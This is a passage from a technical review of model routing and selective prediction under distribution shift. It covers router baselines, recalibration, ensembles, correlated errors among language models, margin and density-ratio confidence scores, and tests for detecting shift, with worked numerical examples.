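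$$
\sigma(\theta_1 - d) - \sigma(\theta_2 - d)
$$

If two models have capabilities of 2 and 0, using the stronger one raises the chance of success by 46 percentage points on a query of difficulty 1. The gain is only 10 points at difficulty −2, where both models usually succeed, and at difficulty 4, where both usually fail. When the capabilities are close, as with Flash and Opus, the gain is small at every difficulty. Even a router that was given the true difficulty of every query, and sent the hardest ones to Opus, stayed within about 0.2 points of random choice.

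The study offers some evidence about shift, because most of the commercial routers sent nearly all queries from a given benchmark to the same model. In experiments by Torti and colleagues, this kind of routing fails on a new benchmark. It can also fail within a familiar subject. If the mathematics questions in the training data are hard, the router learns to send all mathematics to an expensive model, including trivial sums.

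Wang and colleagues also built their own router, which predicts difficulty from hidden states, and trained it both with and without the test category. They measured its predictions with a rank correlation that is 1 when every pair of queries is in the right order and 0 when half of the pairs are. With all categories in the training data, the correlation was 0.59, so about 80% of pairs were in the right order. Without the test category, it was 0.12, or 56% of pairs. For pairs from the same benchmark, the correlation fell much less, from 0.39 to 0.28.

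So the predictor mostly lost its ability to estimate how hard each kind of task is, but kept much of its ability to tell hard tasks from easy ones within a kind. The fall from 0.59 to 0.12 somewhat exaggerates the damage, because the held-out figures combine scores from eight separate predictors, one for each missing category, without putting them on a common scale. The researchers' router also failed to beat the random choice on either familiar or unfamiliar categories.

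### A fair choice of the single model

All of these results depend on which fixed model, or pair of models, the router is compared with. Li and colleagues, for example, report that several routers, including OpenRouter's, fail to beat the "Best Single" model, which they define as the model with the highest average accuracy on the same data they use to score the routers. A developer can't choose a model that way, because it requires the answers to queries that haven't arrived yet.

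In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured the value of this hindsight for routers meant to send each request to a model that will not give a harmful reply. They therefore compared rates of harm instead of accuracy. The value of hindsight, which can't be negative, is the harm rate of the model that looks best on the training data minus that of the model that turns out best on the test data.

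A made-up example shows why shift makes it larger. Suppose two models have these rates of harmful replies on three equally common kinds of request.

| | Fraud | Harassment | Copyright | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 4% | 30% | 12% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 5% | 8.3% |

If a developer splits the requests at random, both halves contain all three kinds. Model B does best in both, so choosing a model with hindsight gives no advantage. If the developer holds out the copyright requests instead, model A does much better on the training data, producing harmful replies 3% of the time compared with 10% for model B. But on the copyright requests, model A produces harmful replies 30% of the time and model B 5%. A router that scored 20% on those requests would do much worse than the hindsight baseline, model B, but better than model A, which the developer would have chosen from the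 training data.

Bhatti and Vaddina found this pattern on HELM Safety, using 44 models' replies to 393 requests in seven categories. Hindsight lowered the baseline's harm rate by 0.003 to 0.030 under random splits, depending on how many models were available, and by 0.045 to 0.113 when whole categories were held out. The table gives harm rates for the held-out categories.

| Number of models available | 2 | 3 | 5 | 44 |
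|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model chosen with hindsight | 0.187 | 0.128 | 0.065 | 0.000 |
| Router | 0.223 | 0.181 | 0.139 | 0.082 |
| Best model chosen on training categories | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.162 | 0.113 |

In every column, the router does slightly better than the fairly chosen model but worse than the hindsight baseline. With all 44 models available, no router could have beaten the hindsight baseline, because for each group of held-out requests, at least one model gave no harmful replies.

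At least 98% of the router's average gain over the fair baseline came from picking a better fixed model, so its wins are not evidence of skill at routing. When Bhatti and Vaddina tuned the router on training data, it almost always ignored the individual request and picked one model for all requests by its average predicted harm. In most cases this was the same model the baseline used, so the router's median advantage was exactly zero. Under random splits, by contrast, the router did vary its choice from request to request, and on average it beat even the hindsight baseline.

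The size of the effect is uncertain. A reply counted as harmful if either of two AI judges classified it as harmful, and with a single judge the largest figure fell from 0.113 to 0.012. One category, copyright, also accounted for much of the difference between random and held-out splits. Only three of seven collections of safety requests met the preregistered criterion for a larger effect under held-out splits.

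Hindsight doesn't explain the results of Li and colleagues. Bhatti and Vaddina reanalysed their data and found that, with all 20 small models available, hindsight gave no advantage, even with whole datasets held out, because the same model was best with or without it. The baseline of Wang and colleagues may contain a little hindsight, since they chose their two models from the 26 they had tested, based on accuracy and price, but that could hardly produce a gap of ten points.

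Torti and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour routing with hidden states scored 0.7007 on held-out RouterBench benchmarks. The best single model scored 0.6618 when they chose it without the held-out benchmark, so the router had a clear lead. With all seven benchmarks in the training data, the best single model scored 0.6994. If they had used that less careful baseline, theirs would have looked like another router that barely beats a single model, if at all.

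## Can recalibration, ensembles or better confidence scores repair the damage?

Recalibration, ensembles and better confidence scores can each repair part of the damage. If the scores still rank answers well after the shift, a few hundred checked answers from the new conditions are usually enough to correct the threshold. If the ranking has worsened, ensembles and better scores can partly restore it. A better score cut the average error rate among one strong image classifier's accepted answers by 20% to 33%, depending on the shift. It hardly helped with an older classifier or with product reviews. Most of these studies compared whole risk–coverage curves, so they don't show whether a threshold set before the shift would still work.

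### What recalibration can change

Recalibration replaces each confidence score with a better estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Developers fit the replacement on held-out cases with known answers and leave the model itself alone. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared several ways to do this. Platt scaling passes the model's raw score $z$ through an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$:

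$$
q = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}
$$

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It can follow patterns that Platt scaling can't, but it has more parameters to estimate, so it needs more data. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and makes the model less confident.

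Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out cases and the cases in use come from the same distribution. When they don't, the correction can fit the cases in use badly. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, fitted temperature scaling on clean photographs. The calibration error was low on slightly corrupted photographs but rose a lot as the corruption became more severe.

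Developers can refit the correction on checked answers from the new conditions, but this affects deferral in the same way as moving the threshold. In the earlier example of harder questions, answers scored 0.80 were right only 60% of the time, and those scored 0.95 only 90% of the time. Recalibration therefore replaces 0.80 with 0.60 and 0.95 with 0.90. A system that requires an estimated 90% chance of being right then accepts only answers whose original score was at least 0.95.

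Recalibrating with a strictly increasing function of the confidence score keeps the answers in the same order, so the risk–coverage curve doesn't change. Platt scaling is such a function when its slope $a$ is positive. Isotonic regression can map several different scores to the same value, and no threshold can then separate them, so it may remove points from the curve but can't add better ones.

Recalibration takes almost no computation, and most of the effort goes into checking answers. With 250 checked answers near a given score, the estimated accuracy at that score is typically within about five percentage points of the truth. Recalibration does not fix a poor ranking of answers by confidence, and the correction goes out of date at the next shift.

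### Temperature scaling can reorder inputs

Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as preserving the ranking of predictions, which is true of the classes for a single input. But deferral depends on how different inputs rank against each other by confidence, and temperature scaling can change that order when there are more than two classes.

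| Input | Logits | MaxProb with $T=1$ | MaxProb with $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 6, 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| B | 8, 5, 5 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Input A has one class close behind its top class, while input B has two classes further behind. Raising the temperature gives these lower-scoring classes more weight, and because B has two of them, its top probability falls more. A system that can accept only one of the two answers would accept B's before scaling and A's after it. This can't happen with two classes, because the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits.

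Liang and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated four-class problem. They multiplied the logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4, which left every predicted class unchanged but gave a different risk–coverage curve each time. So temperature scaling can make the ranking better or worse. Developers normally choose $T$ for good calibration, which does not guarantee the best ranking.

### A separate correction for each kind of input

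Recalibration can improve the ranking when traffic is mixed. In an earlier example, 100 unfamiliar answers got higher scores than 100 familiar ones, although the unfamiliar answers were wrong more often. If a developer recalibrates the two groups separately, each answer's new score is the share of correct answers among those in its group with the same old score.

| Group | Old score | New score | Answers | Correct |
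|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.6 | 0.95 | 80 | 76 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.9 | 0.80 | 40 | 32 |
| Familiar | 0.4 | 0.50 | 20 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.8 | 0.30 | 60 | 18 |

The order within each group is the same as before, but the AUROC over all 200 answers rises from 0.40 to 0.84. A threshold of 0.75 on the new scores accepts 120 answers, of which 90% are right. With the old scores, no threshold gives more than 80% accuracy on the accepted answers, and the only one that reaches 80% accepts 40 answers.

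Correcting the scores separately for each group requires checked answers from every group and a way to tell which group a new input belongs to. The system may be able to infer the group from the input, as Kamath and colleagues' correctness predictor partly did from passage length. Separate corrections don't help with inputs from outside these groups, or with a group in which correct answers no longer tend to score higher than wrong ones.

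### Resetting coverage without checked answers

Operators often have thousands of new inputs and no checked answers to them. They can still move the threshold until the system accepts the share of cases they want. To accept 70% of the new inputs, for example, they set it at the score that 70% of them reach. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, prove how reliable this is. If the operator uses $n$ inputs from the new distribution, the chance that true coverage falls short of the target by at least $\epsilon$ is at most

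$$
e^{-2n\epsilon^2}
$$

With 1,000 inputs, the chance of falling five percentage points short is therefore below 0.7%.

Resetting the threshold to accept a fixed share of inputs keeps the bill or the reviewers' workload steady, but it doesn't control the error rate. In the satellite experiments described earlier, the classifiers were right on only 15% of images under the heaviest cloud. If the threshold were reset to accept 70% of those images, at least 78% of the accepted ones would be mislabeled, even if the confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. The reset can also remove a useful safeguard. If confidence drops on cloudy images, the old threshold defers more of them, and the new one accepts them again. Resetting works better for changes that move the scores but leave accuracy alone, as a reworded prompt might.

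### Corrections that assume one kind of shift

If developers know what kind of shift has occurred, they can sometimes estimate the new error rate from old labels and new unlabelled inputs. For covariate shift, they use importance weighting. Each labelled source case gets a weight $w_i = q(x_i)/p(x_i)$, which is how much more common such inputs are in the target data than in the source data. The estimated risk at a threshold $\tau$ is then a weighted error rate:

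$$
\widehat{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)\ge\tau} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \text{ is wrong}]}{\sum_{i:\,c(x_i)\ge\tau} w_i}
$$

One way to get the weights is to train a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. The source data must contain some of every kind of target input, so a collection of encyclopedia questions can't be reweighted to represent news. Even when the source data meets this condition, the estimate may be very noisy. Suppose ten of 1,000 labelled source cases resemble half of the new traffic. Each of the ten gets a weight of 50, and the estimate is about as noisy as one from 40 equally weighted cases.

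Label shift needs a different correction. The developer multiplies the model's probability for each answer by $q(y)/p(y)$, the ratio of that answer's new frequency to its old one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the earlier disease example, 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones have a symptom. If it now appears in 45% of patients, the new share of sick patients $\pi$ must satisfy

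$$
0.45 = 0.8\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)
$$

which gives $\pi = 0.5$. The correction raises the estimated chance of sickness from 2.4% to 18% for patients without the symptom and from 47% to 89% for those with it. No prediction now reaches a confidence of 0.9, so a system with that threshold sends everyone to a doctor. In an epidemic, that is the right decision.

If the cause is instead a rise in referrals, as in the covariate-shift version of the example, the correction sends patients without the symptom to a doctor unnecessarily. Importance weighting makes the opposite mistake in the epidemic, where it still estimates a risk of 2.4% for these patients. Both corrections take little computation, but we can't tell from the unlabelled inputs which one is right.

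### Accepting predictions with reliable confidence

Fisch and colleagues also propose a different goal for abstention. Their system, calibrated selective classification, accepts a prediction when its stated probability is likely to be accurate, whether high or low. For example, it can report a 30% risk of lung cancer if about 30% of the patients who get that prediction develop the disease. An ordinary threshold would treat 30% as uncertain, though the figure could matter a great deal to a doctor.

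In their example, a model's probabilities are exactly right in one group of cases and too low by a fixed amount in another. The selector stops giving predictions for the second group. Correcting that group's probabilities separately could allow predictions for both groups, but it would need labels from the second.

The selector is a small neural network whose inputs include the model's confidence, the predicted class and several measures of how unusual the input is. Fisch and colleagues trained it on copies of the source images altered by random combinations of rotation, shearing, contrast changes and similar edits, then tested it on 15 kinds of corruption it had not seen. For lung scans, they simulated shifts by changing the mix of 33 hospitals in the training data and tested the selector on 1,337 scans from a new hospital. The calibration error among accepted predictions, averaged over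 coverage levels, was 18–25% lower than with simpler methods such as accepting the most confident predictions.

On the lung scans, selection by confidence mostly kept patients with low predicted risk and rejected a disproportionate number of patients who later developed cancer. The trained selector did this less.

Better calibration among accepted predictions doesn't always mean fewer errors. If a system accepts predictions that are correctly rated as 60% likely to be right, it is still wrong on 40% of them. The method is therefore more suitable when a person will use the probability than when a cascade just returns the answer. It requires labelled source data and a set of realistic alterations to simulate shift, which developers must design for each task. At run time it adds the small network and the measures of unusualness, one of which searches the training set for similar cases. If the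 real shift is unlike the simulated ones, the selector may accept predictions whose confidence is unreliable.

### Ensembles of networks

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several copies of a network, each trained from a different random starting point. The copies tend to agree on familiar inputs but are more likely to disagree on unfamiliar ones, and disagreement lowers the average probability of the top answer.

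In the best-known early test of ensembles under shift, Ovadia and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks against temperature scaling and several other methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 16 types of corruption at five intensities. Every method got worse as the corruption increased, but ensembles were the most accurate and best calibrated under the stronger corruptions. Ensembles of five networks gave most of this benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters didn't show it, so the improvement didn't come simply from model size.

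Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) later measured selective prediction directly in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*. They tested ensembles of five networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and on satellite images from later years than the training data. The last column of the table gives the ratio used in the earlier discussion of gaps, with 0% for a perfect ranking and 100% for a random one.

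| Test data | Method | Accuracy without deferral | Average accuracy over all coverages | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | One network | 56.4% | 70.1% | 58% |
| Corrupted photographs | Five networks | 57.2% | 75.3% | 43% |
| Later satellite images | One network | 50.9% | 74.5% | 31% |
| Later satellite images | Five networks | 55.0% | 79.5% | 25% |

On the corrupted photographs, the ensemble was hardly more accurate than a single network but much better at identifying its errors. On the satellite images, it improved both accuracy and error detection. The ensemble needed no data from the new conditions, but training and running it took five times as much computation.

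Networks trained on the same data can still make the same mistakes. In the earlier X-ray example, every member of an ensemble would probably learn to rely on the chest drain, and all would be wrong together at the second hospital. Training five copies of a large language model is usually too expensive, so developers instead compare existing models, or several answers from one model.

### How much agreement is worth

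Suppose two models each get 30% of questions wrong, and every question has one right answer and three wrong ones. A system returns the models' answer when they agree and defers otherwise. The table compares two scenarios. In the first, the models err independently, and their errors are spread evenly over the three wrong answers. In the second, they give the same wrong answer on 20% of questions and never err together on the rest.

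| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 60% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 3% | 20% |
| Coverage | 52% | 80% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 94% | 75% |

With independent errors, both models are wrong on 9% of cases but give the same wrong answer in only a third of those, so agreement is strong evidence that the answer is correct. With shared errors, accuracy when the models agree is only 75%, compared with 70% for a single model. Coverage is also much higher with shared errors, so if a shift caused the models to share more of their errors, the system would defer less and return more wrong answers.

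Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, every pair did so more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of pairs on another. One pair from different companies gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from the same developer tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, so switching to more accurate models may make their agreement less informative.

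*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same problem in models that judge other models' replies. Three frontier judges from different providers were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges choosing between two replies are each wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that about 5% of their agreed verdicts are wrong, compared with less than 1% if their errors were independent. Choosing judges from different providers didn't help, because their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider.

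Agreement among several attempts by one model is also a useful but imperfect sign that an answer is correct. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) compared reasoning paths from the same model, for five models on three benchmarks. The error rate was generally below 15% when all paths agreed and typically 40–70% when few did. Because the paths come from one model, they can all repeat the same mistake.

None of these three studies compared familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. Models trained on much the same text probably have many of the same gaps in their knowledge. If so, they would share errors most often where deferral is most needed, but this still needs to be tested.

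### Agreement between language models in a cascade

*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) uses agreement between small models to decide when to call a large one. Several small models answer each query, and a similarity measure compares their answers in pairs. If one answer is similar enough to the others, the cascade returns it. Otherwise, it calls Llama 3.1 70B. The table compares this method with cascades that rely on one small model's token probabilities, all limited to 40% of the large model's computation.

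| Task | Agreement | Token probabilities | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD), accuracy | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| Trivia without a passage (TriviaQA), accuracy | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% |
| French–English translation, quality score | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| News summaries, overlap with a reference | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |

Agreement was slightly better on three of the four tasks. Part of its advantage on SQuAD came from choosing the best of several small-model answers, which allowed the cascade to beat the large model. Even a weak second model can help decide when to defer. In translation tests that paired a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one, the cascade used the 1.5-billion-parameter model's translation whenever it didn't defer. Even so, comparing the two models' translations was a better way to decide when to defer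 than using the 1.5-billion-parameter model's own probabilities.

On TriviaQA, only one of the small models was reasonably good, and the answers were a few tokens long. The models disagreed often, and their disagreement was a weak indicator of whether the best one was right. If questions shifted from familiar to obscure subjects, a cascade that used to work well could end up in the same situation and make many unnecessary calls to the large model.

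Soiffer and colleagues argue that their method reduces the risk from distribution shift because it requires no training. This is plausible for the agreement score, which has no fitted parameters that could go out of date. But they didn't test the method on shifted inputs, and the cascade still needs a threshold for how much agreement is enough. The method also calls every small model once for every query, and the delays add up if the models can't run in parallel.

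### The margin between the top two answers

Better scores avoid the cost of extra models. Liang and colleagues propose using the difference between the two highest logits:

$$
c_{\text{margin}}(x) = z^{(1)} - z^{(2)}
$$

A large margin means that the top class's logit is well above the next highest. In the temperature example, input A has a margin of 2 and input B a margin of 3, so B ranks higher. Dividing all the logits by the same $T$ divides both margins by $T$, so their order stays the same. As $T$ gets very small, the MaxProb ranking approaches the margin ranking, because the second-ranked class holds nearly all the probability not assigned to the top class.

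A second version, the geometric margin, first divides each class's logit by the length of that class's weight vector. Each scaled logit measures how far the network's internal representation of the input lies from the boundary for that class. The two versions gave similar results in most of the experiments.

With EVA, a large image classifier, the margin helped most at low coverage. For a mixture of ordinary and corrupted ImageNet photographs, the error rate averaged over coverages up to 10% was 4.5% with MaxProb and 0.2% with the margin. When photographs of new classes replaced the corrupted ones, the rates were 13.1% and 1.0%. MaxProb had given some of its highest scores to wrong answers, which the margin ranked lower. Over the full range of coverages, the error rate fell less, from 5.9% to 4.8% for corruption and from 12.6% to 11.7% for new classes.

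The margin did not help everywhere. On wildlife photographs from familiar and new camera locations, the error rate at the lowest coverages was 1.8% with the margin and 1.4% with MaxProb. On product reviews from familiar and new users, the error rate averaged over all coverages was 14.2% with the margin and 14.0% with MaxProb.

Computing the margin takes no extra data and almost no time, but it requires access to the logits, which many commercial language models don't provide. Liang and colleagues also leave open how to choose the threshold. Scaling the logits doesn't change how the margin ranks inputs, but it does change the size of the margins. If the logits double, so do the margins, and an old threshold accepts more cases.

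### Comparing new inputs with earlier mistakes

Heng and Soh, in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the best possible score. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the model gets right and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, a threshold on the ratio

$$
s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}
$$

lets through the fewest wrong answers for any given share of right answers rejected. This is equivalent to ranking inputs by their true probability of being answered correctly. If a share $\pi$ of all answers is correct, the odds that the answer to $x$ is correct are $s(x)\,\pi/(1-\pi)$, which rise and fall with $s(x)$.

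The true densities are unknown, so Heng and Soh approximate the ratio using training examples that the model got right and wrong. One version measures the distance, in the network's internal representation, from a new input to its nearest neighbours in each set. If the typical distance is 0.5 to right examples and 1.0 to wrong ones, the score is $\log(1.0/0.5) = 0.69$; swapping the distances gives −0.69. Another version fits bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the two sets. Both usually worked best when combined with a score from the logits, such as the margin.

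The table shows the percentage of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over all coverages. ResNet-50 is an older and smaller image classifier than EVA. The combined score uses the Gaussian version and the margin. Each shifted test set also contains familiar data.

| Classifier | Test data | MaxProb | Margin | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | Familiar photographs | 3.32 | 2.33 | 2.26 |
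| EVA | Severe corruption | 6.41 | 5.50 | 5.12 |
| EVA | Sketches | 8.15 | 5.90 | 5.45 |
| EVA | New classes | 8.20 | 6.80 | 5.75 |
| ResNet-50 | Familiar photographs | 9.67 | 8.61 | 8.33 |
| ResNet-50 | Severe corruption | 22.6 | 22.4 | 21.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Sketches | 23.4 | 24.5 | 24.1 |
| DistilBERT | Reviews from new users | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.9 |

For EVA, the combined score was better than MaxProb under every shift, and most of the gain under covariate shift came from the margin. Comparing inputs with earlier mistakes added more when there were new classes. For ResNet-50, the gains nearly disappeared under severe corruption, and MaxProb was the best of the three on sketches. Heng and Soh say their methods outperform all the alternatives with this network, which is true on average but not on sketches. A different combination, the Gaussian version with MaxProb, reached 13.6 on the reviews.

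EVA's internal representation may change less when a photograph becomes a sketch, which could explain the difference. The score is based on the assumption that the model is likely to get an input wrong if it is near inputs the model got wrong before. If a shift moves everything to an unfamiliar part of the representation, the nearest old examples may be of little use for predicting mistakes. The lemma doesn't prevent this problem, because it uses the densities in the data the system receives, while the approximation uses those in the training data.

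The method needs no target data, and it can work with few labelled source examples. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the nearest-neighbour version combined with the margin had an average error of 3.98% on familiar photographs when it used all the labelled training images. With 0.1% of those images, about one per class, the error was 4.81%, roughly the same as with the margin alone (4.83%). Developers can compute and store the examples' representations once, but the system still has to compare each new input with them.

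These experiments covered covariate shift and new classes but not label shift or concept shift. No score of this kind could help with concept shift, which requires new labels.

### Training a model to be less confident

Developers can also change the model so that its confidence is low where it should be. Choi and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss. With $D$ as the labelled training data and $U$ as a second set of examples, they minimise

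$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}(D) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{confidence}}(U)
$$

The second term pushes the model's probabilities on $U$ towards an even spread over all classes. When the goal is to detect new classes, $U$ can be an unlabelled batch of familiar and unfamiliar inputs from the new conditions. Nobody has to separate them, because the first term keeps confidence high on familiar inputs. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the ideal solution gives a familiar image a top probability of 0.70 and an unfamiliar one 0.10.

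The extra training worked very well when the new classes looked different from the old ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the new classes came from four other image collections. With ordinary MaxProb, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images also rejected 72.1% of the familiar ones. After the extra training, a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images rejected only 2.6% of the familiar ones, though the network's accuracy on familiar images fell from 73.9% to 71.2%.

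The benefit was much smaller when the new classes resembled the old ones. When half of the CIFAR-100 classes served as familiar and the other half as new, the share of familiar images rejected fell only from 68.8% to 67.3%, while accuracy fell from 78.3% to 71.8%. In both tests, the unlabelled examples contained the same new classes as the test data, so the results don't show what would happen with inputs of a kind the developers hadn't collected.

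Under covariate shift, a model with low confidence on every unfamiliar input would discard many correct answers. For selective prediction, Choi and colleagues therefore let $U$ be the held-out source examples that the model got wrong. Gatekeeper does something similar to the small model in a cascade. The table gives average accuracy over all coverages on shifted data. For a fair comparison, it includes networks that were only trained further on the held-out examples with their correct labels.

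| Method | Corrupted photographs | Later satellite images | Birds on misleading backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.1% | 74.5% | 94.4% |
| Additional training on held-out examples | 75.4% | 76.2% | 94.7% |
| Training for low confidence on errors | 77.5% | 76.4% | 95.0% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 75.3% | 79.5% | 94.4% |

Ordinary additional training alone produced most of the improvement over a single network on the photographs and satellite images. The penalty added 2.1 percentage points on corrupted photographs and at most 0.3 on satellite images and birds. Training with the penalty beat the ensemble on photographs and birds with a fifth of the computation, but not on satellite images.

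Choi and colleagues report their largest gain on tumour slides from new hospitals, but some of their figures for that dataset can't be right. For example, they report that accuracy at familiar hospitals is 80.6% on all slides and 98.6% on the most confident 90%. Even a perfect ranking could reach only 89.6% on that subset.

Training for low confidence adds no compute to each answer. It requires access to the model's weights, along with a labelled held-out set if the goal is selective prediction, or unlabelled examples of the expected new classes if the goal is to detect them. It also changes the whole scale of the scores, so developers have to choose a new threshold afterwards. In the ideal solution above, for example, a threshold of 0.9 would defer every familiar image.

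## Can a system detect that its confidence has stopped working?

A system can often detect that its inputs have changed, but it usually can't determine from the inputs alone whether its accuracy has changed. Researchers have worked on three separate tasks: flagging a single strange input, testing whether a whole batch differs from the source data, and estimating accuracy on new inputs without checked answers. Success at one doesn't imply success at another, because a strange input can still be easy and a batch can differ from the source data with no loss of accuracy.

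### Unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right

An unfamiliarity score measures how far an input is from the source data, for example by the distance from its hidden state to the nearest hidden states of source inputs. Deferring every input beyond a certain distance also defers some that the model would have answered correctly. In the question-answering experiments of Kamath and colleagues, deferring by unfamiliarity gave ten percentage points less coverage than MaxProb.

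Distance from the source data is also a weak guide to which answers are wrong. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had two small Qwen3 models choose among listed options, such as the topic of a news article, and then gave them new tasks. An error predictor that used only distance had an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.50, which is chance level, for the other. Some of the unfamiliar tasks were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some exam questions that resembled the source data.

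A better rule combines unfamiliarity with the chance of an error. *SCOD* and *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) both study this problem, and the second of these papers derives a rule that accepts an input when

$$
r(x) + \mu\, g(x) \le \lambda
$$

Here $r(x)$ is the chance that the model is wrong if $x$ is a familiar kind of input, and $g(x)$ is how many times more common such an input is in the unfamiliar data than in the familiar data. Suppose there are $k$ unfamiliar inputs for every familiar one, the model has the same chance $e$ of being wrong on every unfamiliar input, and the developer tolerates a chance of error of at most $\lambda$. The weight is then $\mu = k(e - \lambda)$.

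This example uses equal numbers of both kinds, $\lambda = 0.2$, and an input with $r = 0.05$ and $g = 0.25$. If the unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes, every answer to them is wrong, so $\mu$ is 0.8. The left side is 0.25 and the system defers. If they are news questions with an error rate of 60%, $\mu$ is 0.4, the left side is 0.15 and the system accepts. If the error rate on those questions is 20%, $\mu$ is zero and unfamiliarity should have no effect.

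However, developers rarely know $g$ or $e$ in advance. *SCOD* (2024) shows that, without assumptions about the distributions, many methods that use only familiar data aren't guaranteed to learn a good rule. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) found that image classifiers with better detection of unfamiliar inputs often did worse at selective prediction, because the detectors didn't account for mistakes on familiar images. The paper's own method, which combines two scores, matched or beat MaxProb on a wide range of unfamiliar datasets.

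### Choosing abstentions for a whole batch

When many new inputs are available at once, a system can decide which to answer by considering them together. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, call this transductive abstention. Their algorithm fits a classifier $h$ to labelled training data. It then considers every labelling rule $g$ in a known class $V$ that also fits the training data, since any of these could be the true one. It chooses the abstentions that give the smallest loss under the worst such rule:

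$$
\min_{a}\ \max_{g \in V}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(a_i\,c + (1-a_i)\,\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)\neq h(x_i)]\Big)
$$

Here $a_i$ is the probability of abstaining on input $i$, $c$ is the cost of abstaining, and a wrong answer costs 1.

Abstaining wherever the possible rules disagree would be far too cautious. Suppose the right answer is "no" for every input except at most one, and all the training examples are "no". Any of 1,000 new inputs could be the exception, so the system abstains on all of them. If each abstention has a loss of $c = 0.1$, its average loss is 0.1. But only one input can be the exception, so answering "no" every time has an average loss of at most 0.001. The min–max rule takes this limit on exceptions into account.

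Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected loss is at most

$$
c\,\lVert P-Q\rVert_{\text{TV}} + \frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}
$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and also of new inputs, and $d$ measures the complexity of the class of rules. The statistical distance $\lVert P-Q\rVert_{\text{TV}}$ is 0 if the source and target inputs have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. If a tenth of the new inputs come from a region missing from the training data, and the rest resemble it, the distance is 0.1. With $c = 0.1$, $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the bound is about 0.014. A system that answered everything could be wrong on the whole missing tenth, a loss of 0.10. The algorithm achieves this without being told which inputs are in the missing region.

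The assumptions are strong. The same rule must label the training and test data, which excludes concept shift. That rule must belong to a known class of limited complexity, and the training labels must contain no errors. Questions put to a language model rarely satisfy these conditions. The bound is also of little use if the training and test data barely overlap, because it then allows a loss as large as that of always abstaining. Finally, the algorithm needs a procedure that finds the best-fitting classifier for any dataset, a task that is computationally intractable even for many simple classes.

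### Testing whether a batch has changed

A two-sample test compares source inputs with recent ones and calculates how often a difference this large would arise by chance if nothing had changed. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tried many such tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with noise, rotations, missing classes and other changes. The tests worked best overall when they compared the classifier's output probabilities. For each of the ten classes, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measured the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions of that class's probability. Because ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, each had to be significant at 0.5% instead of 5%.

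The table gives the share of simulated shifts that three of the methods detected.

| Number of new images | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class only | 7% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | 15% | 36% | 54% | 72% |

With 100 images, the test on output probabilities caught 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones.

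Some of the detected changes were harmless. In one collection, the source photographs showed objects from one side and the target photographs showed them from the other. The tests clearly flagged the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the target photographs. The tests also flagged the standard division of the digit collection into training and test sets, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. To separate harmful from harmless shifts, the researchers trained a second classifier to recognise target images, labelled the images it most confidently identified as such, and measured the original classifier's accuracy on those. They had to label only 0.1% to 1% of the images. The method still requires some labels, though, and accuracy on the selected images may differ from accuracy on all the target images.

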